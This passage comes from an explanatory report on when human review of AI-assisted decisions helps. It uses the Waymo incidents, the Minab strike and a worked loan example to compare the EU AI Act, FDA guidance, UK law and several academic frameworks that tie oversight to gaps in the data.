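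Some basic facts also remain in dispute. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) quotes the head of Central Command as testifying that the school stood on an active cruise missile base, while archived pages from the school's website place it next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. President Trump said in June that he did not think American forces had hit the school. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, according to Cohen.

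### Different failures need different remedies

In San Francisco and Austin the machine asked for help, while in Minab nobody seems to have asked the question that mattered.

| | San Francisco | Austin | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Whether it was safe to cross | Whether the bus had active signals | That the building was a school |
| Who noticed the gap | Many cars at once | One car | An analyst in 2019, whose note did not reach the target database |
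| What went wrong | People could not answer in time | A person answered wrongly | People approved the target from an old record |
| What might have helped | One message to the whole fleet | A second opinion before driving on | Current images, or a link between the databases |

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. If two assistants had to answer every question, the 20 assistants in the queue example could handle only 10 questions a minute, exactly the average number that arrive on a normal day. Long queues would form even without a blackout. If only the most dangerous 5% of questions, such as those about school buses, needed a second opinion, the normal workload would rise from 10 answers a minute to 10.5.

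If the cars had sent fewer requests for help, the backlog in San Francisco would have been smaller, but people would also have had fewer chances to correct the cars' mistakes. Neither fewer requests nor more staff would have helped in Minab, where the record was out of date. Additional staff using that record would probably have approved the same target faster, but even one person with a current photograph might have stopped the strike.

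### What incidents can't measure

People hear about these cases because something went wrong and someone recorded it. Koopman explains that the school bus reports come mainly from Austin because buses there have cameras that record vehicles passing them. In Atlanta, reports depend on someone happening to see a Waymo car pass a bus. A city with more cameras would therefore seem to have worse cars, even if they behaved the same everywhere.

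The Austin incident also can't show how reliable remote assistants are. One wrong answer could be one in ten or one in ten thousand, and those rates would call for very different remedies. The incident doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers either, since five other vehicles passed the same bus. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars break school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, but a careful comparison would need to count how many stopped buses each group encountered.

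Causes are also hard to separate. The researchers in the heart-sound trial controlled when the AI became unreliable, but investigators of the Minab strike have a single outcome that followed several failures: the unconnected note, the bypassed warnings, the missing specialists and perhaps too much confidence in Maven. Correcting any one of these might have saved the school, or the others might still have led to the strike.

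## Rules and proposals that tie oversight to the quality of the data

A rule that a person must approve every strike would not have saved the school in Minab, because people did approve the target. Lawmakers and designers can instead require more checking when data are missing or old, or when an error would do more harm. Existing laws mostly base oversight on the potential harm. Some newer proposals also base it on the quality of the data, but little evidence supports them.

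A loan application shows why the difference matters. Suppose a freelance designer tells a bank that she earns $4,000 a month, but the payroll database that the bank's software uses has no record of her. The bank gains $1,500 if she repays and loses $10,000 if she defaults, so it should lend only if the risk of default is below 13%. The risk is 4% if her income is what she says and 30% if it is much lower. The bank thinks there is a 70% chance she is right, so the average risk is 11.8% and the expected gain from lending is only $143.

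Bank statements could settle the question. The bank would lend if they confirmed her income and refuse if they didn't, which would raise its expected gain to $728. The statements are therefore worth $585 to the bank, far more than the cost of asking for them. A loan officer who only rereads the application would add nothing. If clients pay the designer in cash and she has no records, an officer may be no more able than the software to determine her income.

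### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the current text, requires the data used to build and test these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also identify any data gaps that would prevent them from complying with the law and work out how to address them. These duties would cover a model trained on data from too few freelancers, but not an income figure missing from one designer's credit application.

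The European Commission's *Article 13* requires developers to give instructions to the organizations that use their systems. The instructions must state the system's expected accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, what input data the system needs. A developer who knows that the model does worse with unconfirmed incomes would therefore have to tell the bank. But the instructions are the same for every applicant, and the article does not explicitly require a notice on the designer's own file.

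The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. A regulator could interpret "context of use" to include the condition of the data, which the article doesn't mention. Its most specific requirement is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Whatever the quality of the data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

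The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank itself to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the bank controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. No other requirement in these articles comes closer to regulating the data about an individual applicant, but "representative" describes a collection of records better than a single one. An income figure from three years ago could be relevant but wrong. None of the four articles requires more human review for a file with poor data than for a complete one.

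These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The date for credit assessment moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to an article in the National Law Review. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, it is now August 2, 2028. A system already in use by then will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

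### What American clinicians should be able to see

In the United States, software that helps clinicians make decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Congress set in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets them in its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under the fourth, clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

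The 2022 version of the guidance recommended that the output show clinicians what is and is not known about the patient, for example missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. According to the law firm Katten, developers should, under the January 2026 version, describe the inputs and data quality, explain the software's limitations in plain language, and include context about the individual patient in the output. A notice such as "lactate pending, normal value assumed" fits this advice well.

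The guidance therefore deals with gaps in one patient's data more directly than the EU's articles do. However, it is not binding, and developers can still sell software that fails the condition if they follow the rules for medical devices. The FDA also does not specify how much checking a missing value should trigger.

The National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether clinicians can really review a recommendation. An early warning score for urgent cases is therefore more likely to count as a medical device, even if it clearly reports every missing test.

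### British rights and the duty to inquire

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions from February 2026. The new rules cover *significant* decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. If no person was meaningfully involved in such a decision, the organization must tell the individual about it, let them respond to and contest it, and have a person step in if they ask.

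If the bank's software refused the loan by itself, the designer could use these rights to send in her bank statements. But she would first have to realize that the software had no record of her income, a burden like the one Robodebt placed on welfare recipients. She would have the same rights if her file were complete, because they depend on how serious the decision is and whether a person was meaningfully involved. These safeguards don't apply if a loan officer was meaningfully involved, which gives the bank a reason to describe even a quick sign-off as meaningful.

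An older rule of English public law comes closer to tying oversight to missing information. In 1976, the House of Lords ruled against an education minister who had ordered Tameside council, near Manchester, to go ahead with reorganizing its schools. Lord Diplock held that a public decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the question properly. Lawyers call this the *Tameside duty*.

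The argument for applying this duty to AI is that an official who signs a recommendation still makes the decision. If a benefits officer can see that a claimant's income figure is three years old, signing without asking for a newer one could be unlawful, however accurate the software usually is. Buying good software would not discharge the duty, because the missing fact concerns this particular claimant.

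The duty is limited because courts let public bodies decide how far to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries were enough. An official who has no sign that anything is missing may have acted reasonably by not asking, so the duty offers more protection against declared gaps than hidden ones. It also applies only to public bodies, so the designer could not use it against a private bank.

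### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

In June 2026, *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from MIT CISR, a business research center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that companies divide work between people and AI according to the ambiguity and risk of each decision. It defines ambiguity as how clearly the data determine the answer, and risk as how serious a mistake would be, including how hard it would be to reverse. Combining the two gives four types of decision, which the paper illustrates with examples from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company.

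| Type | Ambiguity and risk | Example | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Both low | Choosing customers for a marketing campaign | AI does the work, and a person watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low ambiguity, high risk | Changing a customer's phone plan | People set limits in advance and handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High ambiguity, low risk | Suggesting ideas for a campaign | People and AI define the task together, and people monitor the results |
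| Strategic | Both high | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | Executives define the problem, and AI analyzes the options |

Most loans would count as consequential in the matrix, because the bank's rules are clear and mistakes are expensive. The software would handle ordinary applications within limits set by people, like One New Zealand's rule that its AI must never give a customer a wrong price. The designer's application would go to a person as an exception. The matrix does not specify whether that person should ask for bank statements or use their own judgment.

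The missing income also makes the answer less clear, which would move the application toward the strategic type. But no bank would ask an executive to lead a decision about one small loan. This mismatch arises because the matrix sorts kinds of decision, and an information gap may affect only one case of a kind that is usually clear.

The result also depends on whose losses count. MIT CISR describes high risk in terms of financial, operational or reputational damage, and a company will naturally measure the damage to itself. If the designer's income is what she says, the bank would give up an expected gain of $1,040 by refusing her, but she might lose her business. A bank that ignored her loss could class small loans as routine and have no one review her application.

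The researchers based the matrix on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Executives can explain how their companies divide work between people and AI, but interviews can't show whether one division leads to better decisions than another.

### Eighteen questions about a task

Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offer a scoring system for choosing among automation, augmentation and collaboration. Its 18 criteria include whether a task is complex, whether workers need to keep their skills, and how much uncertainty comes from a lack of information. An answer scores 0 points if it favors automation, 2 if it favors keeping a person involved and 4 if it favors collaboration. The researchers then multiply some scores by a weight that reflects the criterion's importance.

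High stakes have a weight of 3, so they add 6 points. A lack of information has a weight of 1, so it adds 2 points if the uncertainty is manageable and 4 if it isn't, which is still less than high stakes add. For the designer's loan, the missing income might add 2 points if she has bank statements and 4 if clients pay her in cash.

In the researchers' trial, photographing biological specimens scored 16, which suggested automation. Five tasks scored between 24 and 30, which suggested augmentation, and three scored 35, which suggested collaboration. If lending normally scored 30, four extra points would bring the designer's application to 34, close to the score that suggested collaboration. The loan officer and the AI would then look for new evidence together, such as invoices or messages from clients. Irons and colleagues recommend this when uncertainty remains too high, because repeating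 the same analysis would not reduce it.

Adding points lets several minor reasons for automation outweigh one major reason against it. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that an ethical reason to keep a person involved might have to override the total. The criteria also omit whether the person can find the missing fact, which largely determines whether involving them would help.

The evidence comes from three case studies of scientific work, with 24 experts and nine tasks. Two researchers scored each task and initially gave opposite answers to about 20% of the questions, so a bank manager without their training might easily get a different total. The scores roughly matched what the researchers expected, but the case studies did not show that the recommended arrangements worked better.

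### From the cause of uncertainty to the next step

Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, propose rules for hospital software that choose an action according to why the software is uncertain.

| What the software finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| High reducible uncertainty and a missing input | Asks for the missing data |
| High irreducible uncertainty, with complete data and a stable explanation | Advises against further tests |
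| High uncertainty about a decision that could do serious harm | Leaves the decision to the clinician |
| A conflict between its advice and a required protocol | Withholds the advice, or alerts a supervisor if following the protocol looks dangerous |
| Too few measurements over time to show a trend | Recommends waiting and measuring again |

The same 20% uncertainty can therefore lead to different actions. If one missing blood test causes the uncertainty, the software requests the test. If it comes from natural variation between patients, the software recommends standard care without more tests. If the decision is about cancer surgery, the software leaves it to the doctor.

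Under the third rule, the software multiplies its total uncertainty by a measure of the possible harm and compares the result with a safety limit. Suppose the limit is 1, and the possible harm is rated 2 for a minor decision and 10 for surgery. With an uncertainty of 0.2, the software can make the minor decision, which scores 0.4, but not the decision about surgery, which scores 2. Each hospital would set its own limits, and an experienced specialist could have a higher limit than a junior doctor.

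For the loan, the first rule is the most useful of the three, because the software would ask the designer for bank statements before involving an officer. It would be less useful if no statements existed, because the software would keep asking for them. The second rule could not apply in that case, because the data would never be complete. The third would pass the application to an officer if the possible harm was great enough, but the officer might have no way to learn more. The expected-loss reasoning in the theory section requires comparing the officer's chance of being wrong with the software's, and the third rule does not include that comparison.

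| Proposal | If she has bank statements | If clients pay her in cash |
|---|---|---|
| MIT matrix | A person handles the exception | A person handles the exception |
| CSIRO criteria | An officer decides with the AI's help | An officer and the AI may search for other evidence |
| CURE-AI | The software asks for the statements | The software asks in vain, or an officer decides |

Hidden gaps are a more serious problem for CURE-AI. On the ward, the software might have every input it was designed to use but no field for recording that a patient looks gray. Under the second rule, it could then treat the uncertainty as natural variation and advise against further tests, even though a nurse could see a reason to test. The rules also require software to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty, which current methods do poorly.

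Zikos and colleagues illustrate their rules with one invented patient and present no test with real clinicians or records. They say the framework would need revision if clinicians using the rules did not order fewer inappropriate tests or break fewer protocols than clinicians using ordinary AI.

### When oversight becomes a formality

Critics argue that organizations can satisfy many of these rules by appointing an overseer who has no effect on decisions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the AI Act requires people to be able to override a system, not just to be present. But a regulator can't easily verify that ability. Authority to reject advice also doesn't ensure that people recognize when they should. In a trial the paper cites, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

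Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI can gradually make people worse at it, because they practice the underlying work less and get used to approving whatever they are shown. Laws require overseers to have certain abilities, such as interpreting outputs, but mostly don't address whether people can realistically use them for every decision. The argument mainly concerns AI agents, which carry out many steps and may ask for approval repeatedly, but a loan officer who approves hundreds of similar applications could develop the same habit.

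Mitchell and colleagues still see a role for human oversight. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and to help people keep track of what the system is doing. They also want employers to rotate staff, train them to recognize fatigue, and make sure they keep practicing the work themselves. The AI Act could help with some of this, since it already requires organizations to give overseers training, authority and support.

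*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) tries to turn the law's general wording into a list of checkable questions for companies that use AI to screen job applicants. The questions include whether overseers can correct the output when the software has misread an application, and whether their disagreements lead to changes in the system. These questions are useful when information is missing, because a reviewer who finds a missing qualification but can't enter it has very little control.

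*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every case can turn into rubber-stamping when there are too many. It recommends that reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's, see a range instead of a single figure, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. It also recommends that employers limit the workload and audit a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the AI. The evidence for judging first is mixed, since it did not protect the doctors in the heart-sound trial. Asking for reasons could help if the reviewer has to state what evidence confirms the designer's income, but "the AI's assessment looks reasonable" would satisfy a weaker version of the rule.

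A loan officer who has eight hours to approve 200 applications can spend 2.4 minutes on each, but confirming an income might take ten. If every file gets equal time, the officer can't properly check anyone's income. But if only 30 applicants have unconfirmed incomes, the officer can check all of them in five hours and still have about a minute for each of the others. Tying oversight to gaps in the data can therefore make review more thorough where it is needed without adding staff, although it would leave less time to notice hidden gaps in the other 170 files.

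Audits could look for approved files that contain wrong data. If 10% of the approved files contain a wrong income, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would need bank statements or other new evidence to recognize the error.
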